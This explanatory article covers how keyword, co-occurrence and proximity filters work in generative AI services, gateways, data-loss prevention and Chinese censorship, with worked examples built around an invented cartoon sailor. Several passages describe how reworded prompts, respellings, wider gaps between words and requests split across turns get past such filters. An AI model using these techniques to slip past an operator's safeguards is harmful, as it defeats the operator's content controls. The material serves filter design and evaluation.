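# Keyword and Proximity Filters in Generative AI, and How Reworded or Disguised Prompts Get Past Them

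## What is a keyword filter, and where does it sit in an AI service?

A keyword filter blocks, masks or flags text that contains a word, phrase or character pattern from a list, called a blocklist. Forums, chat rooms and mail programs have used such filters for decades. Many operators of generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request, now apply them to prompts, the text users enter to describe what they want. The simplest rule blocks any prompt that contains a listed word. Other rules apply only when a word appears together with a particular name, such as that of a public figure or a cartoon character.

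Suppose the operator of an image service wants no pictures of pies and puts the word "pie" on its blocklist. The filter blocks "Draw a cherry pie". Under some settings, it also blocks "Draw a magpie", because "magpie" contains "pie". This is a false positive, a harmless request that the filter blocks. "Draw a round pastry with a lattice crust" gets through, and the user gets a picture of a pie. This is a false negative, a request that the filter should have blocked but didn't.

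A single filter entry can both miss unwanted text and block harmless text. The engineering site engineerguy describes an email user who blocks "inkjet" to stop offers for printer cartridges. The filter misses advertisements that put dashes between the letters, but it blocks a friend's message about an inkjet printer.

### The path of a request

A forum filter judges only the post, while an AI service has to judge at least the user's instructions and the output the model generates from them. The University of Chicago stresses this difference in its account of a study of 14 generative AI tools. An AI service can therefore stop a request at several points. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), which documents an image generator that users reached through the chatbot ChatGPT, lists a full set of these checks, including word lists.

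The check on the prompt usually comes first. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI combined blocklists in several categories with a classifier, a trained model that sorts messages into acceptable and unacceptable. A prompt check examines what the user has typed and, in some products, the earlier conversation. The filter model described in IBM's *AI guardrails to filter content* takes in the complete chat history, so once it has flagged one message, every later message fails too. A prompt check can't examine the image, because it hasn't been generated yet. OpenAI's testers found that harmless words could lead an early version of DALL·E 3 to produce images the company wanted to stop. OpenAI saw this as a weakness of input classifiers in general and a reason to use more than one layer of checks.

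A request can continue after a keyword match. OpenGuard's *Keyword Filter*, a component for AI applications, can reject the prompt, replace the word, or only log the match and let the prompt continue. The filter described in TrueFoundry's *Word Filtering* replaces a matched word with "[FILTERED]" unless the operator chooses other text. If "pie" is blocked, the prompt "Draw a cherry pie" reaches the model as "Draw a cherry [FILTERED]", and the model may well infer the missing word.

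Prompt rewriting, which automatically replaces the user's prompt with an edited version, goes further than masking. ChatGPT rewrote requests before DALL·E 3 received them, both to add detail and to make them comply with the rules. It removed the names of public figures and described branded objects in generic terms. A request that a blocklist would have rejected can then go through in edited form. But the rewriter controls only the prompt's wording, and early DALL·E 3 sometimes drew a public figure even after the name had been removed. Rewriting can also change what the user meant. In one OpenAI example, the rewriter added two human onlookers to a scene of tiny potato kings.

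The model itself may also refuse a prompt. In ChatGPT, the language model that rewrites a prompt can also decline it, and it can draw on the context of the conversation. Its refusals are harder to recognise than a filter's. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) sorts the stated reasons for refusal into length, content policy, misinformation and legal risk. It also describes a tendency of newer models such as GPT-5 to appear to comply in part without ever delivering what the user asked for. A user who gets such an answer has little way to tell which stage produced it.

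Refusals by the model also produce false positives. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) reports tests of the image generator that followed DALL·E 3, using thousands of conversations in which human testers had tried to get round its safeguards. When the system blocked only prompts and outputs, it avoided forbidden output in 95.5% of cases and complied with 94.1% of the requests it should have allowed. When OpenAI added the chat model's refusals, the system avoided forbidden output in 97.1% of cases but complied with only 85.6% of those requests.

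The output check comes last. It inspects the generated text, image, audio or video before the user sees it, so the wording of the prompt no longer matters. By then, though, the service has already used the computing power needed to generate the output, and the check uses more. *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (2025) lists heavy computation and a tendency to false negatives as the known faults of image checks. Small details are especially hard to catch. On 64 hard images, many with only a small offensive area, OpenAI's first classifier for sexual content in DALL·E 3 caught 1.6%. Better training data and a method that examined three crops of each image raised that to 78.1%.

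Services divide filtering differently among the stages. OpenAI tested the finished DALL·E 3 on 500 trial prompts that had been likely to produce images of public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them, and the image component refused another 29.0%. About 0.7% still produced a public figure, and the rest produced images without one.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) compares the prompt check and the image check on the same material. The model made 3,112 pictures from prompts designed to provoke forbidden images, and an automated grader judged that 685 of them broke the rules. The prompt check caught 529 of those (77.2%), the image check 598 (87.3%), and the two together 658 (96.1%). Each check caught some that the other missed, 129 for the image check and 60 for the prompt check. Both checks were trained models, so a word list might score quite differently.

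In the same product's "thinking" mode, the model reasons before it draws and tends to turn bad requests into safe ones. Only 6.7% of images broke the rules in this mode, compared with 22.0% in the ordinary mode. The prompt check caught fewer than half of the thinking-mode violations, presumably because the requests that still produce rule-breaking images are the ones whose wording shows the least sign of a problem.

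Word lists have become less visible at this end of the market. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, also from 2026, describes the first check as a language model that compares the request with policy, and does not include a blocklist among its layers. Word lists remain common in gateways, the software that companies place between their own applications and a model they rent. Gateway documentation shows most clearly how matching works.

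### How a filter matches words

The strictest method matches whole words exactly, including letter case, so "Pie" does not match "pie". Most products ignore case by default, but an operator may want a filter to be case-sensitive. Cloudera's *Content filters in Guardrails* gives the case-sensitive sample entry "CONFIDENTIAL", which would catch a stamp on a document but not the ordinary adjective "confidential".

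Substring matching looks for the listed characters anywhere, including inside longer words. PromptGate's *Keyword Blocklist* works this way, so the entry "foo" also catches "foobar". Word-boundary matching catches a keyword only when no letter comes directly before or after it. With the entry "cat", ByteChef's filter ignores "category", but it also ignores "cats", which the operator may have wanted to catch. In the chat platform Discord's own filter, whoever writes the list can choose between the two methods. According to the filter's developer manual, *Auto Moderation*, an asterisk before or after a keyword allows other letters on that side.

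A regular expression is a compact notation for text patterns. In the expression `\bpies?\b`, each `\b` stands for the edge of a word and the question mark makes the "s" optional, so the pattern matches "pie" and "pies" but not "magpies". Discord recommends that moderators use such patterns instead of trying to think of fifty variants of the same spam phrase, and to match things nobody could list, such as every possible email address. It also warns that a faulty pattern can stop all users from posting acceptable messages.

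For the invented service, the methods give these results:

| Method | pie | Pie | pies | magpie | p-i-e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole word, case counts | match | – | – | – | – |
| Word boundary, case ignored | match | match | – | – | – |
| Substring, case ignored | match | match | match | match | – |
| `\bpies?\b`, case ignored | match | match | match | – | – |

None of them catches the last spelling. The filter needs normalisation for that, which means converting text to a standard form before matching. A normaliser may turn capitals into small letters, replace look-alike characters from other alphabets with plain ones, and strip out formatting, punctuation or spaces. Hexside's *Automod Filter*, the manual of a chat moderation tool, describes one switch for removing formatting and decorative fonts and another for removing spaces. It is useful to keep the second switch separate because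 removing spaces can create false matches. Without its spaces, "Draw the ship I entered" contains "pie", and a substring filter would block it. Normalisation also doesn't help the filter catch the round pastry with a lattice crust, because it changes only how words look.

### From message boards to prompts

In the 1980s, before the web, users of bulletin board systems wrote in "leet", which replaces letters with digits and symbols. One theory is that leet began as a way to get past the operators' text filters. Later forum software replaced listed words with asterisks regardless of context, and users responded by adding stray punctuation and misspelling words on purpose.

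Email made the contest much larger. The first spam filters were hand-written rules, according to Brian Hayes's *How Many Ways Can You Spell V1@gra?* (*American Scientist*, 2007). A rule might reject any message with "Free softwares!!" in the subject line, but the filter needed another rule when the next message offered "Cheap softwares!!" Even so, *A Plan for Spam* (2002), by the programmer Paul Graham, reports that searching for the single word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection, with 1.2% false positives. Graham spent about six months on such rules, but found the last few percent of spam very hard to recognise. As he made the filters stricter, they also blocked more innocent mail, an error he considered ten times worse for most users than letting spam in.

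Graham then wrote a statistical filter. It used about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 ordinary ones to calculate, for each word, the probability that a message containing it was spam. It then scored new mail on the fifteen words that gave the strongest evidence either way. An innocent message with one suspicious word could pass because its other words lowered its spam score, whereas a blocklist would reject it for that one word. Disguising words could also make spam easier to catch. When spammers replaced a letter with a zero, the filter learned the new spelling from the next batch of spam and treated it as stronger evidence than the normal spelling.

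Hand-written rules also came to detect some of the tricks. In February 2003 the journalist Declan McCullagh complained on his mailing list, Politech, about spam with spaces between its letters. Fortin and McGroarty (2003) replied. Fortin's copy of the spam filter SpamAssassin had already penalised the message for "gappy" text.

Hayes tried to find out how common disguised spellings were. He read about 10,000 spam messages and found 113 spellings of one drug's name, then searched for each in the 88,324 spam messages he had received over three years. The undisguised spellings were by far the most common, and his filter sent nearly all the messages to the junk folder regardless of spelling. Respelling therefore seems to have gained the senders little against a filter that learns. A fixed list is easier to evade because it matches only the spellings somebody has entered.

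Generative AI services adopted the keyword filter, an older tool that needs upkeep. A month after opening the image generator DALL·E 2 to a small group, OpenAI wrote in its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) that it had improved the text filters. It later drew on that experience for DALL·E 3's blocklists.

### Why operators still use lists

Speed is the easiest advantage to measure. SafeLLM's *L1*, a vendor's description of its first filter layer, reports that a scan takes under 0.01 milliseconds, compared with roughly 20 to 70 milliseconds for the layers that use AI models. The algorithm searches for all the listed phrases in one pass through the text, so the time depends on the length of the text and hardly at all on the length of the list. SafeLLM says this layer rejects about 40% of known attacks and forbidden content, which supports using it as a first layer but hardly as the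 only one.

A keyword list also saves money. The filter described in API7's *Configure Keyword Guardrails* runs before the gateway calls the model's provider, so the company does not pay for answers to rejected prompts.

Keyword filters are also predictable, since the same text checked against the same list gives the same result. An administrator can test a rule in a minute. The documentation for LiteLLM, another gateway, shows how by blocking the word "blue" and typing "hi blue". According to the University of Chicago's account, users of AI tools complained that identical requests could get different decisions, and that the explanations were too generic to show what had gone wrong. With a word list, the operator can at least tell users which word was blocked. Sometimes the exact word is also what the operator cares about, as when a company wants to keep its chatbot from mentioning an internal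 codename.

A keyword list can be changed without retraining a model. Discord advises moderators to add new words during a raid, when many accounts flood a community with the same message. OpenAI extended its blocklist of public figures after the DALL·E 3 trial and planned to update its blocklist of living artists as needed. It is harder to decide how to handle a word that is harmless in most sentences. Banning "pie" outright would block ordinary prompts about baking. For such cases, OpenGuard's filter can be set to require that a prompt contain all the listed words, instead of any one of them.

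## How does a rule that pairs a name with a restricted term work?

An operator can block a combination of words by requiring them all at once, which leaves each word usable alone. A co-occurrence rule fires when all its listed words appear in the same text, at any distance. A proximity rule also requires the words to be close together.

Suppose a company owns a cartoon sailor, Captain Marlow, and lets an image service draw him as long as he never smokes. The service's operator can't ban his name, because it wants users to ask for him. It has no reason to ban "cigarette" either, since other characters may smoke. Instead, it writes a rule that "Captain Marlow" may not appear within five words of "cigarette". "Captain Marlow" is a protected name, one the filter treats specially. "Cigarette" is a restricted term, a word the filter allows alone but blocks in some combinations.

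### Building the rule

The operator starts with a list of names and their aliases. The entry "Marlow" covers "Captain Marlow" and "Capt. Marlow", but it also matches the English town of Marlow and misses any nickname that leaves out the surname. Word order can also matter. Check Point sells data-loss prevention software, which scans documents and messages for confidential information before they leave a company. According to Check Point's *Advanced Options for Data Types*, a list entry "John Smith" does not match "Smith John" unless the administrator changes a setting.

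The operator next lists the restricted terms. "Cigarette" and "cigarettes" are obvious entries, but "pipe" is riskier because it also matches the pipes on a ship. Keeping names and terms on separate lists saves work, because ten names and fifty terms make 500 forbidden pairs but the operator maintains only sixty entries. Trellix's *Proximity Operator page* documents this kind of rule. The administrator picks two values, either of which can be a whole dictionary, and sets how close together they must appear.

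The two keyword lists in a proximity rule should not share any words. Broadcom's *Keyword proximity matching in a policy is not working properly* describes a rule that fired even though the words seemed too far apart. The administrator had put the same keywords on both lists, so a single "cat" counted as a pair with a distance of zero.

The third part is the window, the stretch of text in which the filter looks for both words. The operator can then add exceptions, which cancel a match. For example, in a Trend Micro mail filter, a rule that excludes "juice" can match a message about orange soda but not one about orange juice. Finally, the operator chooses an action. The image service blocks the prompt.

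### The rule as a formula

Number the words of the prompt from 1 upwards. Let i be the position of a listed name and j the position of a restricted term. The filter blocks the prompt if at least one such pair satisfies

|i − j| ≤ k

where k is the largest distance that still counts as close. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference matters, so it makes no difference which word comes first. A name of two words needs a convention, and here the filter counts from "Marlow". The image service has set k to 5.

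In "Draw Captain Marlow smoking a cigarette", "Marlow" is word 3 and "cigarette" is word 6. The distance is 3, and the filter correctly blocks the prompt.

"Draw Captain Marlow refusing a cigarette for an anti-smoking poster" has the two words in the same positions, so the filter blocks it too, which is a false positive. No choice of k can separate these two prompts, because the rule uses only the distance between the words, and that distance is the same in both.

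In the prompt "Draw Captain Marlow on the deck of his ship at sunset, smoking a cigarette", "Marlow" is word 3 and "cigarette" is word 14. The distance of 11 is over the rule's limit, so the prompt gets through even though it asks for exactly what the rule is meant to prevent.

An exception for "anti-smoking" would allow the poster, but it would also allow "Draw Captain Marlow smoking a cigarette in front of an anti-smoking poster", because the filter can't identify which part of the sentence the exception applies to.

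If a prompt repeats the name or the term, only the closest pair matters. Raising the distance limit k never unblocks a prompt, so it cannot increase missed violations or reduce false positives. When k is at least one less than the number of words in the prompt, every pair is close enough, and the proximity rule becomes a co-occurrence rule that blocks any prompt containing both the name and the term.

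### Choosing the window

An operator can measure the window in words or characters, or use a natural unit such as a sentence or the whole prompt. The table applies five windows to six prompts. The character count covers the gap between the end of "Marlow" and the start of "cigarette".

| Prompt | Should the filter block it? | 5 words | 10 words | 30 characters | Same sentence | Whole prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
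| Draw Captain Marlow smoking a cigarette. | yes | block | block | block | block | block |
| Draw Captain Marlow on deck. He is smoking a cigarette. | yes | – | block | block | – | block |
| Draw Captain Marlow on the deck of his ship at sunset, smoking a cigarette. | yes | – | – | – | block | block |
| Draw Captain Marlow refusing a cigarette for an anti-smoking poster. | no | block | block | block | block | block |
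| Draw Captain Marlow cleaning the beach of bottles, cans and cigarette ends. | no | – | block | – | block | block |
| Draw two panels. In the first, Captain Marlow feeds the gulls. In the second, a detective in a wet raincoat puts out a cigarette. | no | – | – | – | – | block |

With a window of five words, the filter misses two of the three violations and blocks one harmless prompt. If the operator raises k to 7, the filter also catches the prompt with two sentences, without blocking any more harmless ones. At 8, it also blocks the harmless prompt about beach cleaning. It catches the third violation, the sunset scene, only at 11, so an operator who wants to catch all three has to accept at least two false positives. At 16, the filter also blocks the harmless two-panel comic.

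The 30-character window happens to do well on these six prompts, but long words can push nearby keywords outside it. In "Captain Marlow enthusiastically extinguishing another cigarette", the two keywords are only four words apart but have 40 characters between them, about as many as in the beach prompt. A character window is easier than a word window to apply to Chinese or Japanese, which don't put spaces between words.

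A sentence window follows the grammar more closely, since a name and a term in the same sentence are more likely to belong together. It fails when a pronoun replaces the name in the next sentence, as "He" does in the table. The software also has to detect where each sentence ends, and a crude method would end one after "Capt." in "Capt. Marlow". Many image prompts are strings of phrases separated by commas, with no full stop, so the window covers the whole prompt.

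A whole-prompt window catches all three violations, because the rule applies however far apart the two words are. But a longer prompt is more likely to contain both words for unrelated reasons. A user who pastes in a chapter of a story and asks for an illustration could easily trigger the rule.

### Proximity settings in data-loss prevention

The most detailed public documentation of proximity rules comes from data-loss prevention. A nine-digit number might be a US Social Security number or an order number, and a nearby word helps the software decide which. A rule that pairs "Marlow" with "cigarette" matches text the same way, but the second word makes an otherwise acceptable request for Marlow unacceptable instead of confirming what the first match is.

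In Microsoft Purview, a set of tools for protecting company data, a rule has a "primary element", such as a nine-digit number, and "supporting elements", which count only if they appear within a set number of characters of it. Microsoft's *Learn about sensitive information types* gives an example with a 250-character window, in which an account number, a name or a date of birth can serve as support. One nine-digit number in the example does not match because its window contains only part of a person's name, and the whole name must fall inside the window.

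Purview also gives each pattern a confidence level. High confidence returns the fewest false positives but may miss more, while low confidence does the reverse. An operator can use such levels instead of a single cut-off. The image service, for instance, could block Marlow and "cigarette" when they appear within five words of each other, and only log them when they are farther apart but within fifteen.

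Google's Sensitive Data Protection calls the nearby word a "hotword" and sets separate windows before and after the main match. The sample code in Google Cloud's *Customizing match likelihood* inspects a text with two numbers in the format of a medical record number. "MRN" appears within the ten characters before one of them, so the software raises that number's likelihood rating from "possible" to "very likely". The other number stays at "possible". The rule changes only this rating, and a company decides separately what to do with the result. A hotword can also lower the rating, so it can act as an exception for nearby matches.

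Separate windows are useful when the telling word normally comes first, as a label does. They would be risky for Captain Marlow, because a filter that checked only the text after his name would miss "Put a cigarette in Captain Marlow's hand".

The same number can mean different distances in different products. In Symantec's software, a word distance of 10 doesn't count the keywords themselves, so the window spans 12 words, according to a passage from the administrator's guide included in the forum thread *keyword proximity matching* (2012). This corresponds to k = 11 in the formula above.

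Character counts vary even more. Mimecast's *Content Examination* describes counting from the end of the first term to the start of the second, which gives about 11 characters for "Captain Marlow smoking a cigarette". Trend Micro counts from the first letter of one keyword to the first letter of the next, which gives 17. A window that starts after the name and must contain the whole restricted term needs 20. With a setting of 15, only Mimecast's method would block the prompt.

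Vendors recommend distances that are long compared with a typical prompt. Microsoft advises 300 characters for new custom rules and warns that "anywhere in the document" produces too many false positives. But in a troubleshooting example, Microsoft suggests widening a keyword list from 300 characters to anywhere in the document, presumably because the narrower window had missed something. Palo Alto Networks' default is 200 characters, according to its *Customizable Proximity Keyword Distance*. Administrators can now choose up to 1,000 because the fixed distance was sometimes too strict and sometimes too loose. Google Cloud caps the total window at 1,000 characters, while Skyhigh Security allows up to 10,000, according to its *Keyword Rules*.

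Practitioners often set a shorter distance. Practical 365's *New Interface and New Capabilities Make It Easier to Manage Sensitive Information* describes a rule for finding passwords with the window cut from 300 characters to 80, because a word like "password" would probably be close to the password itself. Broadcom's *Configuring DLP policy to look for Azure Information Protection classification label* advises reviewing a few test incidents before setting the maximum distance, and says that "less is better". Trend Micro says a small number, such as 10, usually makes scanning faster.

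According to a notice reposted on PUPUWEB (2026), Microsoft removed a looser form of proximity matching from Purview's built-in rules in February 2026 to reduce false positives, and warned customers that they might see fewer detections.

None of these distances transfers directly to prompts. Skyhigh equates 200 characters with about 30 words, so Microsoft's 300 would be about 45 words, and all six prompts in the table are shorter than that. A 300-character window is moderately strict in a long contract, but for these prompts it would work the same way as a co-occurrence rule.

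### Keyword combinations on WeChat

The best-documented rules that pair names with other words come from Chinese censorship. WeChat, the country's most popular chat app, checks messages on its own servers. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, has worked out many of its rules by sending test messages. The group's report *Censored Contagion* (2020) calls each rule a keyword combination. A combination has one or more components, and WeChat blocks a message only if it contains all of them, whether or not they are adjacent. A combination with two or more components is therefore a co-occurrence rule.

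One group of rules concerned Ren Zhiqiang, a property tycoon and longstanding critic of the Communist Party. He went missing in March 2020, shortly after publishing an essay that attacked the government's response to the coronavirus. A Hong Kong newspaper report, SCMP's *China’s WeChat censored thousands of keywords tied to the coronavirus pandemic*, says that his name alone did not trigger censorship. In combination with certain words it did. Citizen Lab's *Censored Contagion II* (2020) lists these examples, with the dates on which the tests found them:

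| Form of the name | Other component | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Ren Zhiqiang | cover up the facts | 17 March 2020 |
| Mr Ren | missing | 29 March 2020 |
| Mr Ren | open letter | 12 April 2020 |
| Ren Cannon, from a nickname | red second generation | 13 April 2020 |

The rules on the list cover his full name and two aliases, a respectful short form and a nickname, each paired with its own sensitive word. They don't seem to combine every form of the name with every sensitive word, as a filter using two separate lists would.

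Ruan, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues (2020) demonstrated such a rule directly in *The Intermingling of State and Private Companies*, a study of WeChat around the Communist Party's 2017 congress. They sent "Xi Jinping", "strongman politics" and a short name for the congress from a Canadian account to one registered to a Chinese phone number. Each term arrived when sent alone, but a message containing all three did not. WeChat does not notify the sender when it blocks a message.

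Ruan and colleagues point out that a rule with many components generally has a narrower target than a rule with few, but even a five-component rule can catch ordinary news. Citizen Lab had found 516 coronavirus combinations by mid-February 2020, one of which was "pneumonia", "Li Keqiang", "Wuhan", "premier" and "Beijing". Li was the premier, and a neutral report of his work during the epidemic could easily contain all five terms. Because the rule doesn't limit the distance between terms, a long article is more likely to match.

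Such rules also need constant upkeep. About a year after the congress, 75.7% of the 531 combinations that Ruan and colleagues had found no longer triggered censorship. During the epidemic, the number of blocked combinations grew instead, reaching 2,174 in Citizen Lab's tests by the end of May 2020.

A rule can also pair a restricted term with an ordinary word instead of a name. In *Chinese Wall or Swiss Cheese?*, Rambert, Weinberg and colleagues (2021) studied China's national firewall, which inspects unencrypted web traffic crossing the country's border. They found a short list of keywords that the firewall always blocked and a longer one that it blocked only if the request also contained the English word "search". They tried 10,000 other common English words and three Chinese words related to searching, and none had the same effect. The rule appears to use "search" as a rough sign that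 someone is looking for a topic.

### Recovering hidden rules

Outsiders can't read a list kept on a company's servers, so they can only send text and observe what happens. In *Missing Links*, Knockel, Kato and Dirks (2023) did this systematically on eight search platforms in China, including the search engines Baidu, Sogou and Microsoft Bing and the microblogging site Weibo. They tested 505,903 keywords that researchers had already found on other Chinese censorship lists, and recovered 60,774 different keyword combinations. One platform, Douyin, blocked their testing before they finished this experiment.

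Knockel and colleagues first had to decide what form a rule might take. WeChat's rules behave like unordered sets, so the words "Xi", "Jinping" and "gif" trigger the rule in any order. An ordered sequence would match "Xi Jinping gif" but not "gif of Xi Jinping". A regular expression could be stricter still by forbidding overlaps, so that it would ignore "Xi Jinpingif", where two of the words share a "g". Knockel and colleagues chose the ordered sequence as the more cautious assumption. If a platform ignores order, its rule shows up as several sequences, up to six for a rule with three words. The model has no term for distance, so it can identify the words in a rule but not how close together they must be.

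The researchers also had to tell a censored search from one that had no results. For platforms that didn't notify users of censorship, they built queries that should always find something. On Bing, for example, they searched for pages containing either "microsoft" or the text under test, so an empty page meant censorship. Some platforms returned results, but only from approved sources such as state media or verified accounts. The researchers call this soft censorship, as opposed to hard censorship, where the platform returns nothing.

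Once a text had triggered a rule, an algorithm found the words responsible. Applied to an ordered rule against "Marlow" followed by "cigarette", it would treat the text "Draw Captain Marlow smoking a cigarette on deck" roughly as follows:

1. It cuts text from the end, halving the uncertain stretch each time, until it has the shortest opening that still triggers the rule: "Draw Captain Marlow smoking a cigarette". The final "e" must be the end of a keyword.
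2. It looks for the start of that keyword in a similar way and arrives at "cigarette".
3. It tests "cigarette" alone. Nothing happens, so the rule must need another word.
4. It searches the earlier text and finds "Marlow". The two words together trigger the rule, and the search stops.

Each test halves the number of possible positions, so about ten tests are enough to locate one end of a keyword in a text of 1,000 characters (2^10 = 1,024). Some platforms gave inconsistent answers, so the researchers repeated each isolation twice more, an hour apart, before accepting a result.

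Many names were censored even without a companion word. The researchers tested 18,863 names of notable people individually and found that 1,054 were censored on at least one platform, some only because the name contained other blocked text.

The number of rules is a poor measure of how much they block. Baidu had 559 soft-censorship rules containing the character for Xi, many of them insults or puns on Xi Jinping's name. Bing had only one, but it covered every query with that character. To compare breadth, the researchers estimated how many web pages contained all the words of each rule. By that measure, Bing's political and religious censorship was broader than Baidu's, although Baidu had more rules. Pairing terms lets an operator block more narrowly, because each added word shrinks the set of texts a rule can match, but the operator then needs more rules to cover the topic.

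Weibo and Sogou restricted the same searches differently after the former premier Li Keqiang died in October 2023. *Chinese censorship following the death of Li Keqiang* (Knockel and Dirks, 2023) reports that Weibo soft-censored every search for the Shanghai hospital where he reportedly died, while Sogou did so only when the search also contained his given name, "Keqiang". Weibo also restricted all searches for "Unfortunately Not You", a pop song whose title people used to hint that they wished another leader had died instead. Sogou restricted searches for the song only when they included certain other words, such as "Keqiang", so a search for the title alone could still return ordinary results.

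The tests also suggest what happens when two rules match the same text. On Baidu and Sogou, different rules allowed results from different sets of approved websites. When a query triggered two of these rules, the same one applied regardless of which rule's terms came first in the query. Knockel and colleagues infer that the software goes down its list of rules and stops at the first match. In a filter built this way, the order of the list determines the action. If a rule that only logs a match is listed above one that blocks, a prompt that triggers both will go through.

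The model did not fit every platform. Jingdong, an online shop, blocked the Chinese word for "gun" and a longer term for a gun that shoots nets, but it allowed the shorter term "net gun", which contains the blocked word. An exception for "net gun" might explain part of this pattern, but the researchers found only that the surrounding characters seemed to matter.

Bing's hard censorship fit this pattern worst. The algorithm returned only four supposed rules for it. All contained sexual words, and most were nonsensical. One was the word "you" three times, followed by an obscene phrase. The researchers suspect they had encountered a model trained to detect pornographic searches. Such a model classifies the text as a whole, so there may have been no list of words for the algorithm to find.

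## Which name and word filters are documented in generative AI?

Outsiders can only infer rules like Bing's from the searches that fail. Companies that sell filters for AI applications publish how their software matches text, because customers have to write the word lists themselves, but those lists stay private. Operators of consumer services such as ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney usually publish neither the list nor the method, so most of the evidence about their filters comes from users whose requests failed.

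### Word lists on two cloud platforms

AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes the word filter in Amazon Bedrock, a service through which companies rent AI models. The filter looks for exact matches in prompts and responses. A customer can enter up to 10,000 items, each a word or a phrase of up to three words, and can also switch on a profanity list that AWS maintains. For each item, the customer chooses separately for prompts and responses whether the filter blocks a match or only reports it.

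AWS suggests using the filter for names of competitors and products, and an operator could also enter "Captain Marlow". But each item has a single text field, so the operator can't add a second term or set a distance between the two. Entering "Marlow smoking cigarettes" would match only those three words in a row. To allow Marlow but block content in which he smokes, the operator would do better with denied topics, a separate AWS feature that lets customers define subjects to avoid, such as illegal investment advice.

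Microsoft considers the standard content filters on Azure, its cloud platform, sufficient for most purposes and offers blocklists for terms specific to one customer. A list holds up to 10,000 terms, each either exact text or a regular expression of up to 1,000 characters. Customers can apply a list to prompts or to the model's answers, and Microsoft supplies a list of English profanity. A new term takes effect in about five minutes.

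If the filter finds a match in the prompt, the application receives an error. If it finds a match in the answer, it cuts the text off there, and the application receives the preceding text with a note that a content filter ended the reply. Unless the developer has planned for this, the user may see half a sentence and no explanation.

Azure's blocklists have no setting for pairs, but a regular expression can express one. For Captain Marlow, the pattern would be

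`\bMarlow\b(\W+\w+){0,4}\W+cigarettes?\b`

Here `\w+` matches a word, `\W+` matches the spaces or punctuation between words, and `{0,4}` allows zero to four repetitions. The pattern matches the name, then at most four other words, then the restricted term. This implements the rule |i − j| ≤ 5 when the name comes first. A second pattern with the keywords swapped covers the other order.

Long lists in this notation can exceed Azure's limit of 1,000 characters per item. Ten names and fifty terms, averaging eight letters each plus a separator, take up about 540 characters, so an item has room for a pattern that covers one order but not both. Microsoft documents the notation and leaves the rules to its customers, so there is no public record of how many write proximity rules this way.

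### Gateways and the edges of a message

In API7's gateway, a filter entry is likewise either literal text, which matches wherever it appears and in any letter case, or a regular expression. The operator can apply each entry to requests, responses or both. The gateway checks structured content one segment at a time, so a match can't begin in one message and end in the next.

This limit matters when a filter looks for a name and a term together. A user might write "Draw Captain Marlow on deck", receive the picture, and then write "Now put a cigarette in his hand". The name is in the first message and the term is in the second, so no pattern can match the two together, even if the gateway reads the whole conversation. IBM's filter model, which reads the whole chat, could in principle connect them.

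API7's manual also uses the word "window", but to mean the set of messages the filter checks, not a distance between words. In *Guardrail Policy Behavior*, the "input message window" covers the complete request by default. An operator can limit it to the latest turn, which suits coding assistants that resend the entire conversation every time, because an old message would otherwise keep triggering the filter.

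An operator also cannot block only the combination of two words by writing a separate rule for each. When several API7 rules apply to a request, a block from any one of them stops it. Rules for "Marlow" and "cigarette" would therefore block any request containing either word.

Kong, another gateway maker, has a filter that accepts only regular expressions. Operators can put these on a deny list or an allow list, according to Kong's *AI Prompt Guard Policy*. The filter scans only messages written by the user, so it doesn't catch a forbidden name in the model's reply.

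A configured rule may also never run. In API7's gateway, a rule has no effect until the operator attaches it to traffic, and a faulty regular expression disables the whole rule. A rule attached to one model doesn't run when a request reaches that model through a load-balancing group. An operator who reads only the list of rules could easily overestimate the service's protection.

### LiteLLM's paired lists

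LiteLLM is the only gateway here with a rule specifically for two kinds of word, although its main manual page doesn't mention it. That page lists 27 ready-made categories, from violence to unlicensed medical advice. The filter ignores letter case and matches single words at word boundaries and phrases as substrings. Every keyword has a severity level. A threshold of "high" blocks only the most serious entries, "medium" (the default) also blocks the middle group, and "low" blocks everything on the list. A category can also have exceptions.

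The filter can run before the model receives the prompt, while the model is answering, or after it has answered. A filter that runs during the answer checks each chunk of text as it arrives, so it might miss a name split across two chunks. When a user uploads a picture, a vision model writes a description and the filter searches it for keywords. The result depends on the wording of the description, so a picture described as "a sailor with a pipe" would pass a filter that looks for "cigarette".

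The pairing rule appears in LiteLLM's policy templates, ready-made category files for particular laws. One covers practices banned by Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, such as social scoring and reading employees' emotions. ishaan-jaff (2026), in *Add French language support for EU AI Act Article 5 guardrail*, added a French version to the public code. It has four lists:

- "identifier words", mostly verbs such as "create", "develop" and "rank"
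- "additional block words", such as "social behaviour" and "employees' emotions"
- phrases that the filter always blocks, such as "social credit system"
- exceptions, including phrases that indicate research

A word from the first list triggers a block only when the prompt also contains one from the second. Matching pairs of words catches requests that a filter for a fixed phrase would miss. For example, the filter blocks a test prompt about how to create a system that rates the social behaviour of employees. The prompt never mentions social credit, but it combines "create" with "social behaviour". The filter allows a question about how to assess a team's performance fairly.

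This design doesn't require the first list to contain verbs. An operator could put protected names there and restricted terms in the second list, which would give the rule for Captain Marlow. The code compares the block words with text called `sentence_lower`, so the window appears to be a sentence.

Before this change, the templates' paired lists didn't work. Greptile, an automated code reviewer, pointed out that the software loaded paired lists only if the file also borrowed keywords from another category. Neither the new French template nor the existing English one did, so the software silently skipped about half of the French file. The tests had still passed because every prompt used to check blocking contained an always-blocked phrase. ishaan-jaff changed the loading condition and added a test that only a working pair could pass. The fix also switched on the English pairs, and Greptile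 warned that requests that had been going through might now fail.

The exceptions had a different fault. The filter matched them even inside longer words, and any match cancelled the checks for both the pairs and the always-blocked phrases. The French word "jeu" (game) was an exception meant for questions about fiction and games, but it also occurs inside "enjeu" (a stake or an issue), so any prompt containing "enjeu" would have escaped these checks. ishaan-jaff replaced the short words with phrases such as "in a video game" and confirmed that a prompt with "enjeu" no longer got through.

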